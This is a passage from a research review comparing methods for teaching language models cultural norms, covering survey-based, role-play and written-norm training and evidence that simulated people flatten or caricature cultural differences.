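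In the last test, 24 people learned about a foreign culture, half by talking to a CulturePark model and half by talking to GPT-4. They then answered Hofstede's questionnaire as an exam. The CulturePark group's answers were closer to the correct scores, with an average distance of 176 compared with 216 for the GPT-4 group. The CulturePark group also rated the experience higher, at 4.3 out of 5 compared with 3.0, and many participants found GPT-4's replies vague. But only two people used each model for each culture, so one good learner could have determined a culture's result. The exam also covered stated values, the same subject the CulturePark models were trained to discuss.

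These results are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are out of date. A more recent experiment had less favourable results. In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2026) trained newer models on 1,000 examples per culture from each of several datasets, then averaged the results of five tests of cultural knowledge, survey answers and open-ended replies.

| Set-up | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B |
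|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.2 | 57.8 |
| Role-play prompt only | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| CultureLLM data | 58.3 | 68.1 |
| CulturePark data | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| CAReDiO data | 62.5 | 70.0 |

Telling the model to answer as someone from the culture worked about as well as, or better than, training on either older dataset. On the WVS questions alone, Qwen2.5 7B did slightly worse after training on CulturePark's data than with no adaptation.

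Yao and colleagues' own data also consists of explicit questions and answers, but they select examples that are typical of a culture and different from what other cultures would say. Training on this data beat the role-play prompt by 3.1 points for Qwen and 1.4 for Gemma. The choice of examples seems to matter a good deal, and the weak results of the older datasets don't mean that explicit training cannot work.

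### Adding everyday situations to survey data

Adilazuarda and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B adapters trained on survey answers did no better on their own cultures than on others. In the same study, they tried adding Wikipedia articles about each culture and NormAd, a collection of social norms with everyday situations in which they apply. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on different combinations of the data.

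To compare the results, they introduced a score for cultural distinctiveness, C-DIST. It measures how close each culture's adapter comes to being the best one for that culture:

$$\text{C-DIST} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{i,i}}{\max_j M_{j,i}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cultures, and $M_{j,i}$ is the score of culture $j$'s adapter at classifying offensive texts from culture $i$. Suppose the Korean adapter scores 36 on Korean texts and the Turkish adapter, the best of the ten on those texts, scores 45. Korea then contributes 36/45, or 0.8, to the average. If every adapter were the best on its own culture, C-DIST would be 1.

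The table also gives results on MMLU, a general test of subjects such as mathematics, biology and chemistry.

| Training data | Llama C-DIST | Gemma C-DIST | Qwen C-DIST | Llama MMLU | Gemma MMLU | Qwen MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 68.3 |
| Wikipedia | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 26.3 | 8.2 | 58.3 |
| NormAd | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 19.6 | 8.1 | 65.6 |
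| Survey and Wikipedia | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 49.0 | 47.1 | 68.2 |
| Survey and NormAd | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 50.4 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
| All three | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 52.6 | 64.9 | 67.3 |

Adding NormAd to the survey data raised distinctiveness in all three models, from 0.76 to 0.89 in Llama but only from 0.92 to 0.94 in Qwen. No other combination improved on the survey data alone in every model. More cultural text did not always help, since using all three sources together gave the lowest or joint-lowest score in each model.

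C-DIST has a flaw that makes Qwen's high scores hard to interpret. If all ten adapters behaved identically, each would tie for best on every culture and the score would be a perfect 1. A high score can mean that the adapters have learned ten different cultures, or that training has hardly changed the model. Llama's improvement is more convincing, because its adapters also ranked higher on their own cultures once NormAd was included. Llama was also the only model whose average score for classifying offensive texts rose substantially, from 29.6 with survey data to 40.9 with NormAd added, while the scores of the other two models moved by less than one point.

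This gives some support to the idea behind CLCA, since a model seems to learn more about a culture when it sees how values apply in particular situations. But it doesn't test implicit learning, because NormAd states its norms and describes situations rather than giving the student conversations to learn to continue.

Some of the apparent benefit of survey training probably came from the model producing more usable answers, which had little to do with culture. In the base version of Llama, which has not been trained to follow instructions, survey data raised the classification score from 23.8 to 27.2, but the share of invalid responses also fell, from 20.1% to 14.7%. The instruction-tuned version also gave far fewer invalid responses after training, but the paper reports its score afterward as both 28.0 and 29.6, both below the 30.0 it had before.

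### Effects on knowledge and other abilities

Adilazuarda and colleagues also conclude that cultural training can interfere with factual knowledge. Survey training lowered the instruction-tuned Llama's MMLU score from 45.4 to 42.8, although the paper's text describes this as an improvement. The base model's score fell from 35.1 to 33.6.

Much of this probably happened because the models stopped answering in the required form, rather than because they lost knowledge, and Adilazuarda and colleagues suggest something similar. Gemma scored about 8 after training on Wikipedia or NormAd alone, when guessing among MMLU's four options would give about 25. Lost knowledge alone would not push a score below chance. The base Llama's results also fit this explanation. Its Turkish adapter scored 19.7 and its Bengali one 48.7, although both had trained on English versions of the same survey. Opinions on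 topics such as family are unlikely to have taught the Bengali adapter the academic subjects that MMLU tests.

A model that cannot answer ordinary questions properly is less useful, even if it still has the knowledge. Li and colleagues found no general loss of this kind when they tested CulturePark's models on 21 reasoning and language tasks. The damage therefore seems to depend on the model and the training data.

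A study of ordinary instruction data also found drawbacks, with almost no cultural benefit. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tagger to find cultural content in 5.6 million training examples. It marked 65% of the sampled web text as cultural, but only 12% of a popular instruction dataset and under 1% of a reasoning dataset. They then further fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on only the cultural part of an instruction dataset, about 475,000 examples.

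| Test | Before | Change after cultural fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NormAd (social norms) | 70.8 | +0.2 |
| BLEnD (everyday cultural knowledge) | 32.8 | −0.8 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 67.0 | 0.0 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 60.1 | −5.0 |
| Global MMLU (general knowledge) | 53.5 | −1.6 |

The selected examples included translation requests and questions about festivals, so the result is better evidence about filtering existing data than about datasets written to teach norms. It still shows that training on a large amount of culture-related text can fail to improve a model's grasp of how people should behave. CLCA's controls with cultural facts led to a similar conclusion on a much smaller scale.

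Sahu and colleagues had more success when they kept the whole dataset and added labels to it. A base model trained on the labeled data scored 8.0 points higher on NormAd than one trained on the same data without labels, and the same on mathematics. The labels covered subject, task, place and language as well as culture, so the gain may not have come from the cultural labels.

Liu and colleagues' survey results for CLCA cannot show whether role-play training has similar costs, because they cover only one kind of question.

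### How survey training can flatten opinion

Training on common answers creates another problem, because a model can match more respondents by ignoring the ones who disagree. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, measured this within countries. She trained models on 15 WVS questions and tested them on six others, using personas of respondents from 12 countries. Alongside accuracy, she compared the spread of the model's answers with the spread of people's answers:

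$$\sigma_r = \frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}}{\sigma_{\text{people}}}$$

Each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's do, and a ratio of 0 means the model gives every persona the same answer.

The most accurate model was a version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model built on Llama 3.1 70B. Survey training raised its accuracy from 49.7% to 57.9% but lowered its spread ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. The trained model kept 70% to 87% of the spread in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States, but only 11% in Nigeria. Its accuracy was still higher for Nigeria (60.9%) than for the United Kingdom (53.5%), so anyone looking only at accuracy would have thought it represented Nigerians better.

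When asked how justifiable it is for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, the model answered 1 for all 1,544 personas. This misrepresents respondents in Kenya, whose average was 3.44, although most people would be glad to hear that answer from an assistant. GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also gave the same answer every time.

The original Llama 3.1 70B gave answers that varied more than people's, with a ratio of 1.22. Ordinary instruction training cut this ratio to 0.59 before the model saw any survey data, so survey training was not the main cause of the lost variety. The gap between Western and other countries also first appeared during instruction training, and survey training widened it.

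The type of survey training also matters. Tulu was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to teach a model to prefer one to the other. Ziaei also tried supervised fine-tuning, the method used in CLCA, on the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B. Accuracy rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the spread ratio fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. In principle, supervised training need not reduce the spread, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real mix of answers. But in the main test Ziaei always took each model's most probable answer, which hides minority opinions even if the model has learned them. Sampling answers at random instead barely helped the DPO models, and she didn't try it on the supervised one.

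*Aligned but Flattened* found a much larger loss from supervised fine-tuning. Its researchers trained six models on the answers of 20 WVS respondents from each of 14 countries, with one model covering all the countries. They measured diversity by comparing the answers of personas from different countries:

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - S(y_i, y_j)\right]$$

The similarity $S$ is 1 when two answers are identical, and close answers get partial credit on questions with an ordered scale. The average is over questions and over pairs of personas from different countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, human respondents scored 37.9.

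After training, all six models matched respondents better, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but lost most of their diversity. In the three models that are also CLCA students or close versions of them, diversity fell from 31.2 to 5.1 (Qwen2.5 7B), from 24.5 to 3.9 (Llama 3.1 8B), and from 26.9 to 5.7 (Mistral 7B). Across the questions, human respondents used an average of 3.6 different answer options, while the trained models used between 1.1 and 1.7.

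Partial credit encourages some of this behaviour. When asked about trust in people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Few respondents' answers are far from that option, so it earns a decent score even though it isn't the most common view. Leaving American and Australian respondents out of the training data didn't solve the problem, so their answers were not the cause.

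The human figure of 37.9 includes disagreement between individuals as well as differences between national averages, so a model could fall below it and still represent each country's average correctly. But a diversity of about 5 allows only very small differences of any kind.

Both studies found that accuracy can improve while variety disappears, but their results differ on how much of that loss supervised fine-tuning causes. They used different models, amounts of data and measures, so it is unclear which result is more typical, or whether role-play training has the same effect. Liu and colleagues' KL score penalises a student for giving everyone the same answer when real people disagree, but they did not report the spread of their students' answers or the differences between countries.

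### Writing norms down before answering

Explicit norms can also help without changing the weights of the model that answers. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two models. A norm generator takes a situation and generates the norms that apply, and a second model, the responder, answers with those norms in its prompt. In one example, someone asks for advice about sunscreen, and with the norms in its prompt, the responder also mentions what clothing is appropriate for the location.

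To train the generator, the researchers started from 610 written norms covering 124 countries and regions. For many of these norms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three scenes: one where someone has yet to act, one where they follow the norm, and one where they break it. The generator had to name the same norm for all three scenes, which teaches it to separate what people do from what others expect of them. A student model that only imitates conversations has no direct way to learn that difference, and may copy norm violations as readily as behavior that follows the norm.

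Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 483 questions from SafeWorld, a collection of requests that have culturally sensitive answers. They measured coverage, the share of responses that mention at least one of the relevant norms. A model judged all the responses, and two people also rated the responses to a sample of 50 questions.

| Set-up | Coverage, model judge | Coverage, human raters |
|---|---|---|
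| Responder alone | 52.4% | 51.0% |
| Responder fine-tuned on example answers | 58.8% | 55.0% |
| Untrained generator with three examples | 74.1% | 75.0% |
| NORMCRAFT | 76.8% | 73.0% |

Most of the improvement came from writing the norms down, and training the generator added little. Human raters scored the untrained generator two points higher than the trained one, though a difference that small could easily be chance. In another test, an untrained Qwen3.5 4B served as both generator and responder, and coverage still reached 75.4%, compared with 57.6% when the same model was asked to reason in general terms before answering. The model could evidently already produce many of the relevant norms but did not use them unless it had to write them out.

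Of the models in these experiments, the fine-tuned responder comes closest to testing implicit against explicit norms. It learned from the answers of a teacher model that was given the norms, but it was never given them itself. It did worse than NORMCRAFT on SafeWorld, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of social knowledge fell from 94.0% to 83.5%, while NORMCRAFT's rose to 97.7%. On another collection, CultureBank, 34.9% of the norms the responder mentioned were correct, compared with 28.1% for NORMCRAFT. The comparison is not quite equal, since NORMCRAFT uses a second, larger model every time it answers.

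Coverage also favours explicit methods because it counts the norms that a response mentions. A tactful reply that follows a custom without naming it scores zero, as would the guard's reply in CLCA's shopping-mall scene. NORMCRAFT is therefore good evidence that explicit norms improve advice about a culture, but it provides little evidence about how a model behaves as a participant in a conversation.

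The method transfers well. The same trained generator raised coverage for all 14 responders tested, by between 13.5 and 36.4 points, and the smallest models generally gained most. People can also read and correct the written norms, which is impossible with habits stored in a LoRA adapter.

### Rewarding agreement with written norms

*CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to make Qwen2.5 3B more likely to give answers that support written norms. The norms came from 62 WVS questions on which countries' most common answers differ, with each country's most common answer turned into a norm. One Turkish norm, for instance, puts work first even if that means less spare time. The model wrote its own answers to questions about values, and GPT-4o mini compared them with the norms. An answer earned a reward of +1 if it supported a norm, −1 if it contradicted one, and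 0 if it did neither.

The researchers compared this with supervised fine-tuning on CultureLLM's example answers. Averaged over nine countries, with a separate model for each:

| Test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | CultureRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to WVS answers | 72.5 | 75.9 | 79.5 |
| Content moderation | 41.2 | 42.7 | 48.3 |

The WVS result is weak evidence because the norms come from the same survey. The moderation result is more convincing because the model judged texts that were not used in training. CultureRL's gain on moderation was more than four times that of supervised fine-tuning.

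Zhao and colleagues also describe a case where a model could identify a value but did not apply it. The supervised and CultureRL models for Iraq could both pick the country's majority answer on related survey questions. But when a user asked whether someone who had cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care, the supervised model offered general considerations, while the CultureRL model answered yes and cited the importance of family in Iraq. In a wider comparison of 100 questions, GPT-4o preferred CultureRL's answers for most countries. However, GPT-4o was given the survey-based norms when it judged, so the comparison partly measured whether CultureRL had learned what it was rewarded for.

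Rewarding a country's most common view also risks making a model's answers less varied. Ziaei tried a similar reward, which gave more credit to answers that were more common in the persona's country. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the spread ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Zhao and colleagues don't report the spread of their models' answers separately.

Another result suggests that part of the benefit carries over between countries. Training a single model on all nine countries raised its average similarity to the WVS to 82.8 with CultureRL and 79.5 with supervised fine-tuning, both higher than with separate models. The combined model had nine times as much training data, which may explain the whole improvement, but the extra data helped even though it was about other countries.

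### Why the two approaches cannot yet be ranked

No published experiment directly compares CLCA with these methods. Liu and colleagues declined to make the comparison because the rival methods train on the WVS, which is also used to test CLCA. Their objection is reasonable, because a model that has already seen a survey's questions and answers has an advantage on it, whatever it has learned about the culture. Yao and colleagues make the same point about CultureLLM, which slightly outscored their own method on WVS questions with Qwen2.5 7B.

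This is a reason to use a different test rather than avoid the comparison. Results from separate papers can't replace it, because the researchers used different models, countries and measures. CLCA lowered a KL score on WVS questions, CulturePark's models classified offensive texts, and NORMCRAFT's responders mentioned norms in their advice. Even on the same kind of test, Yao and colleagues' results depended heavily on the starting model, and a simple role-play prompt can match training that once looked impressive.

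A fair experiment would train copies of one model on equal amounts of role-play, survey answers and written norms for the same countries. It would need at least two tests unlike any of the training data, one with questions about values and one with situations where the model had to act on them. If role-play teaches implicit norms, its advantage should be larger on the second test. The researchers would also have to measure the spread of the model's answers and its general abilities, since it could improve on either test while getting worse in other ways.

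The best method may be a mixture of explicit and implicit training. CLCA already includes labels that state customs outright, and it works better with them than without. Adilazuarda and colleagues started with survey answers and got their most distinctive models by adding everyday situations.

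## Checks of simulated conversations against human data

A model can learn about a culture from everyday scenes only if they portray it accurately. In CLCA, Llama 3.1 70B writes the conversations and GPT-4 filters them, so nobody from the five countries sees them before the student model trains on them. Liu and colleagues asked people from each country to rate a small sample afterwards. Other researchers have compared models' judgments of everyday conduct with those of thousands of people, though not in conversations.

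### Ratings of CLCA's own data

Liu and colleagues recruited two English-proficient raters from each country through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The raters read five conversations per country, all of which had passed GPT-4's filter, and judged whether the 320 intent labels were plausible. The table shows their verdicts alongside the improvement in the survey test, averaged over the seven student models.

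| Country | All labels accepted | Cultural labels accepted | Average fall in KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 97% | 92% | 0.027 |
| UK | 86% | 89% | 0.005 |
| China | 84% | 75% | 0.034 |
| Mexico | 83% | 71% | 0.032 |
| Germany | 74% | 61% | 0.055 |

Everywhere except the UK, raters accepted labels that cite culture less often than labels in general. This is unsurprising, since a label with no cultural claim, such as "Offering help", is hard to get wrong. But the cultural labels are the part of the data meant to work as instruction, and raters rejected nearly two in five of the German ones.

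People accepted the labels least often for Germany, which had the largest survey gain, and most often for Japan and the UK, which had the smallest gains. Five countries are too few to establish a trend, but the student models' survey scores don't depend on people finding the training data accurate.

Whole conversations did somewhat better, at five out of five for China and Japan and four out of five for the other countries. But the raters sometimes disagreed completely, with one calling a conversation an excellent example and another calling it impossible for the culture. One rater pointed out that their verdict reflected only their own region. Liu and colleagues combined the label ratings by majority vote but don't explain how they settled disagreements between two people.

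The sample was also very small. Japan's 92% could be 23 of 25 labels, all from the same five scenes. The raters saw no rejected conversations, so their ratings can't show whether GPT-4 kept the more accurate ones.

A more basic problem is that a plausible conversation may not be distinctive of one culture. The shopping-mall scene would be believable in most of the world. A harder test would remove the names and places and ask raters which of the five countries a conversation came from. Liu and colleagues conclude only that the data captures "some cultural nuances" and call for larger studies.

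### Everyday norms in 90 societies

A much larger comparison covers the kind of norm that CLCA tries to teach. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models to estimate the average ratings that people in 90 societies gave to everyday scenarios. The ratings came from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people rated how appropriate the scenarios were, from −2.5 to 2.5. The study combines 15 behaviours with ten situations to make 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant.

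They first measured whether the models got the size of the differences right. If $m_{s,c}$ is the real average rating of scenario $s$ in society $c$, and $\hat{m}_{s,c}$ is the model's estimate, the size ratio is

$$\frac{1}{150}\sum_{s=1}^{150}\frac{\mathrm{SD}_c(\hat{m}_{s,c})}{\mathrm{SD}_c(m_{s,c})},$$

where $\mathrm{SD}_c$ is the standard deviation across societies. A ratio of 0.5 means that the estimates vary half as much as the real ratings do. They also measured whether the models knew which societies were stricter, by correlating the estimates with the real ratings across societies for each scenario.

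| Model | Size ratio | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All four models made societies look too similar and often got wrong which ones were stricter. Random noise in the survey explains only a little of this. After correcting for it, the size ratios were between 0.47 and 0.54, and the correlations between 0.26 and 0.40.

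The models predicted general manners well. Within a single society, their estimates for the 150 scenarios had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with people's ratings. The estimates were also more spread out than people's ratings, so a general tendency toward cautious numbers doesn't explain why the models' estimates differed so little between societies.

The models captured cultural differences much better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.12 for bargaining and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about norms that involve vulgarity, which would give models more to learn from. They treat this explanation as provisional because they had only 15 behaviours. If it is right, it is a problem for CLCA, because people seldom put implicit norms into words and the training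 scenes consist mostly of talking.

The human samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of the respondents in each society were students. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its correlation with the human data, and the societies' averages on three other values agreed fairly well with representative surveys. The models still underestimated the differences when the researchers reworded the question or changed the scale.

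A teacher model with the same weakness would write Chinese and German conversations that differ too little, or in the wrong ways. In the supplementary results, the models reproduced only 17% to 28% of Latin American societies' deviation from the average of all societies, compared with 18% to 29% for Western societies and 26% to 44% for Asian ones. If Mexicans rated a behaviour one point above that average, a model would typically place it about a quarter of a point above.

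Llama 3.1 70B was not among the four models Eriksson and colleagues tested, but it is older and less capable than all of them, so it is unlikely to know these differences better. They also tested ratings rather than dialogue. A model might write a convincing Japanese refusal without being able to estimate how Japanese people would rate one. It might also know a norm but not use it in a scene, much as the models in the NORMCRAFT experiments often left out relevant norms unless they first had to write them down.

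### Caricature and flattening

Simulated people can misrepresent a culture in two opposite ways. Flattening removes real differences, while caricature exaggerates them. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, put both on a single scale. For each survey question, they average the countries' answer distributions and measure how far each country is from that average, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, $D$. They then divide the result for simulated people by the result for real ones:

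$$\text{CDP} = \frac{\sum_{q,c} D(p^{\text{model}}_{c,q},\, \bar{p}^{\text{model}}_{q})}{\sum_{q,c} D(p^{\text{people}}_{c,q},\, \bar{p}^{\text{people}}_{q})}$$

Here $p_{c,q}$ is country $c$'s answer distribution for question $q$, and $\bar{p}_q$ is the average over countries. A score of 100% means the simulated countries differ from each other as much as the real ones do. Scores below 100% indicate flattening, and scores above 100% indicate caricature.

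Chae and colleagues simulated 300 respondents per country with each of four models, using six World Values Survey questions and a personality test. When the prompt gave only a country, the models exaggerated the divergence between countries, producing 184% to 501% of the real amount. With detailed personas, the same models understated it, producing 14% to 59%.

Both results warrant some caution. The detailed personas' traits were drawn without regard to country, so some flattening of the differences between countries was almost inevitable. The country-only prompt described all 300 respondents identically, and if most of them chose the same answer, the countries could look far apart for that reason alone. The measure also ignores direction, so two countries could swap places without changing the score.

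The caricature result doesn't necessarily contradict that of Eriksson and colleagues, whose models underestimated differences when given only a society's name. Their models were estimating an average rating, while the models that produced caricatures were answering as individuals. CLCA's teacher model receives a country, a few phrases about its values, and each character's age, gender and occupation. This is more than a country name but less than a detailed persona, so these results don't show whether it would exaggerate or underestimate differences.

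A model can also flatten and caricature at the same time, much as a stereotype does, by making people within a group too alike and groups too different from each other. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the demographic profiles of 1,000 survey respondents and asked the models 55 questions about values. They counted how often a model's answers were closer to the centre of the respondent's demographic group than the respondent's own answers were. This would happen about 50% of the time for a randomly chosen member of the same group. The rate was 83% for Qwen2.5 72B and 81% for GPT-5.1, but only 55% for Llama 3.1 70B. Five of the seven models also exaggerated the differences between groups.

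A high rate partly reflects sensible prediction. If a model is told only that someone is 45 and middle class, the centre of that group is a reasonable guess. But always choosing the centre is a poor way to create characters, since every security guard would behave like the average one.

When the models read a conversation with the respondent instead of a profile, the average rate fell from 66% to 44%. Zhong and colleagues think compact labels evoke a group's typical member, while a conversation contains evidence about the individual. CLCA's instructions to the teacher model use compact labels such as "highly hierarchical". However, Zhong and colleagues grouped people by traits such as age and education rather than country, and their models were reading conversations, not writing them.

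Liu and colleagues acknowledge the danger of stereotypes and caricature. They cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who warn in their title that models replacing human participants "can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups".

Models can even get a cultural difference backwards. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta et al., 2026) compared six models with 598 European American and Latin American participants, who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. European Americans said they would express self-assertive emotions, such as pride and anger, more strongly than emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt. All six models did the opposite when answering as European Americans, although training text represents this group well, possibly because developers train models to be warm and agreeable. A teacher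 model with the same tendency could make its characters too friendly in every country.

### New names in the same story

CLCA creates many of its scenes by rewriting generic ones with local names and places, which can leave the plot unchanged. Models seem to do something similar even when they write from scratch. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026) had five models write children's stories in English on 125 topics, with a story on each topic for children of each of 193 nationalities. The models included Llama 3.3 70B, which is closely related to CLCA's teacher.

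A classifier trained to identify the intended nationality did so almost perfectly. Masking the words most strongly associated with each nationality, such as names, foods and sports, lowered its accuracy to chance. The masked words made up between 9% and 17% of the vocabulary, depending on the model. Masking the same number of random words lowered its accuracy much less.

The remaining text also became more alike across nationalities. The overlap in four-word sequences rose by 29% in Llama 3.3 70B's stories. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the models mostly insert cultural markers into a shared narrative, a pattern they call templated localization.

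The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. The classifier was trained only on complete stories, and one trained on masked text might still find some differences. Stories for the same nationality also remained slightly more alike than stories for different nationalities. The overlap in exact wording was only about 3%, so the stories share only a loose template.

Some of the markers were stereotypes, but fewer than 2% of any country's markers appeared in the researchers' list of stereotypes. In GPT-4o mini's stories, the stereotypes were offensive on average for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia.

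The same masking test would also work on CLCA's conversations, though 509 is a small number for training a classifier. If Japanese and Mexican scenes were indistinguishable once names and places were masked, the student model could learn very little from them about how behavior differs between the two countries.

### One model or two

The way researchers set up a simulated conversation can introduce errors unrelated to a model's knowledge of culture. CLCA uses two copies of its teacher model. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024, using older models, that when a single model wrote both parts, the conversations were smoother but the characters were too agreeable. This bias was large, and a student model can inherit it.

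When the characters bargained over an item for sale, they agreed on a deal in 94% of conversations if one model wrote both characters, compared with 30% if two separate models did. In other scenes, two strangers at a party tried to find out whether they had a friend in common. They first mentioned the right friend 13% of the way through the conversation on average with one model, compared with 39% with separate models. The single model had access to both lists of friends, so it had a character ask about the right person.

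Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations by the single writer and had it play one character at a time. Its dialogue became as natural as the writer's, but it also reached a deal in 93% of the bargaining scenes. At the party, it copied the writer's habit of suggesting names early but lacked the knowledge that had made this work. It barely improved at finding the shared friend.

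This is direct evidence that a student model learns the flaws in simulated conversations along with their style. It also supports CLCA's use of two models, although private goals don't guarantee realistic disagreement when both copies of Llama have the same training. An easy check would be to count how often characters refuse or fail to agree in each country's conversations, but Liu and colleagues don't report these counts.

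### Filters, written norms and real people

Liu and colleagues rely on filtering to improve the data. Filtering is the only remedy they tested separately, and it clearly improved Llama 3.1 8B's survey score, but its effect on the accuracy of the conversations is unknown. If the newer GPT-5 has little information about how conversational norms differ between societies, GPT-4 is unlikely to judge these differences reliably.

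Norms written down by people are another possible safeguard. CLCA already draws some scenes from the Cultural Atlas and *Social Chemistry 101*, but these sources supply only the subject of a scene, and Llama still generates the characters' behavior. Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for the Atlas scenes, so the effect of those scenes is untested.

A third option is to collect data from members of the culture. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* introduces Re³Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants chose situations they considered realistic and revealing about their culture, ranked the values at stake and wrote a response. They did this both for what they thought their community expected and what they personally believed. Unlike CLCA's data, the dataset therefore separates norms from personal values.

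The researchers also compared simulated people with the participants. The simulated people's values were further from a community's values than those of random samples of its members. They varied less between demographic groups and were closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people. In nearly every culture, they were closer to the values participants attributed to their community than to participants' own values. Models may therefore be better at reproducing a culture's public image than its members' own opinions. That could be enough for teaching some norms, but the World Values Survey mostly measures people's own opinions.

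Participants' answers to a general values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The comparison relies on a model to sort the values into categories, and it concerns individuals rather than countries. Even so, it suggests that real people's survey answers are a weak guide to their priorities in everyday situations, which would be a problem for any method that tests conduct with a survey.

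Re³Culture could replace some of the teacher model's guesses, but the main analyses do not involve training a model on it. It contains participants' written answers to situations rather than conversations, so it can't show how people hint, interrupt or decline a second offer. Researchers could still have a teacher model act out the same situations and compare its characters' choices with the participants' answers.

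Recorded conversations between real people would be the closest match to what CLCA tries to simulate. Liu and colleagues suggest using them but have not tried it, and say the effect is unknown.

### Other languages and less documented cultures

CLCA covers five large countries, and all its training conversations are in English. A student model therefore cannot learn from them when to use some of the clearest signs of rank and familiarity, such as Japanese honorific verb forms and Spanish *tú* and *usted*.

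Simulating conversations in the local language would not necessarily make them more accurate. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in the local languages of 16 societies. The estimated differences between societies grew, closing 22% to 69% of the shortfall, but the correlations with real ratings rose only slightly. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the four models captured the real differences between them in either English or Arabic. For Latin American personas, Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that all six models matched the human results better overall in English than in Spanish.

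Less documented cultures are likely to be harder still, though the evidence for this is limited. The models in the everyday norms study made larger errors for less developed societies, but most of this pattern disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how much its ratings varied between scenarios.

Liu and colleagues left the study of cultures with fewer resources to future work. Conversations simulated for these cultures would also be harder to check, because the filtering model may have less information about their norms and qualified raters may be harder to find. The researchers suggest collecting more data from people in those cultures, which would bring back much of the cost that simulated conversations are meant to avoid.

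## Tests of norm-following in multi-turn interaction

Good survey answers don't show that a model would follow cultural norms in conversation. When a survey asks whether greater respect for authority would be good, the question already identifies the issue, and the model only has to pick a number. In CLCA's shopping-mall scene, the guard has to notice that the tourist is older, recognise that this should affect how he speaks, and find suitable words, all while giving directions to a restroom.

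Models' stated values are a weak guide to their choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire on ten basic values, then 15,000 multiple-choice questions about dilemmas from Reddit, where each option expressed a different value. The models' priorities on the questionnaire had an average correlation of only 0.32 with the values they chose in the dilemmas. The correlation was also low for 47 American participants, at 0.41. Most of the models gave similar answers to the questionnaire. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed more, with an average correlation of 0.70 with the other models' answers, but this difference almost disappeared in the dilemmas, where every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.99.

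The gap also varies by country. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with 56 values in the context of a particular country, and separately which of two actions they would take there. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match between values and actions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.51 for the United States, 0.38 for Nigeria and 0.30 for Uganda. Several other models were also less consistent for African and Asian countries, though Gemma 2 9B was not.

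Both studies still had models choose from a written list. *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that a real test of cultural competence needs simulated conversations or studies with users, because a competent model has to pick up new cues and repair misunderstandings during an interaction.

### A simulated encounter with unstated norms

Two of CLCA's three authors have since helped build a simulation of this kind. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu and colleagues created 1,264 scenarios: 359 for Japan, 333 for New Zealand, 242 for Saudi Arabia, 216 for France and 114 for China. Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote them around norms from two existing collections, one of which draws on the Cultural Atlas.

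In each scenario, the model under test, called the learner, talks with a character played by a larger model, Gemma4-31B. The learner is given a setting, a goal, the character's name and their relationship, but no nationality or personality to play. The character knows the relevant norms and may grant the learner's goal only if the learner respects them all. The character can turn cold or refuse, but must not explain the norms, hint at them or correct the learner.

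In one scenario, the learner wants a long-term freight and cold-storage contract from Stacey Wilson, a 41-year-old logistics director in New Zealand. She is warm and jokes easily, but expects directness and practical figures. If the learner takes her relaxed tone as permission to be vague about business, she stalls. She also expects the learner not to reopen agreed terms.

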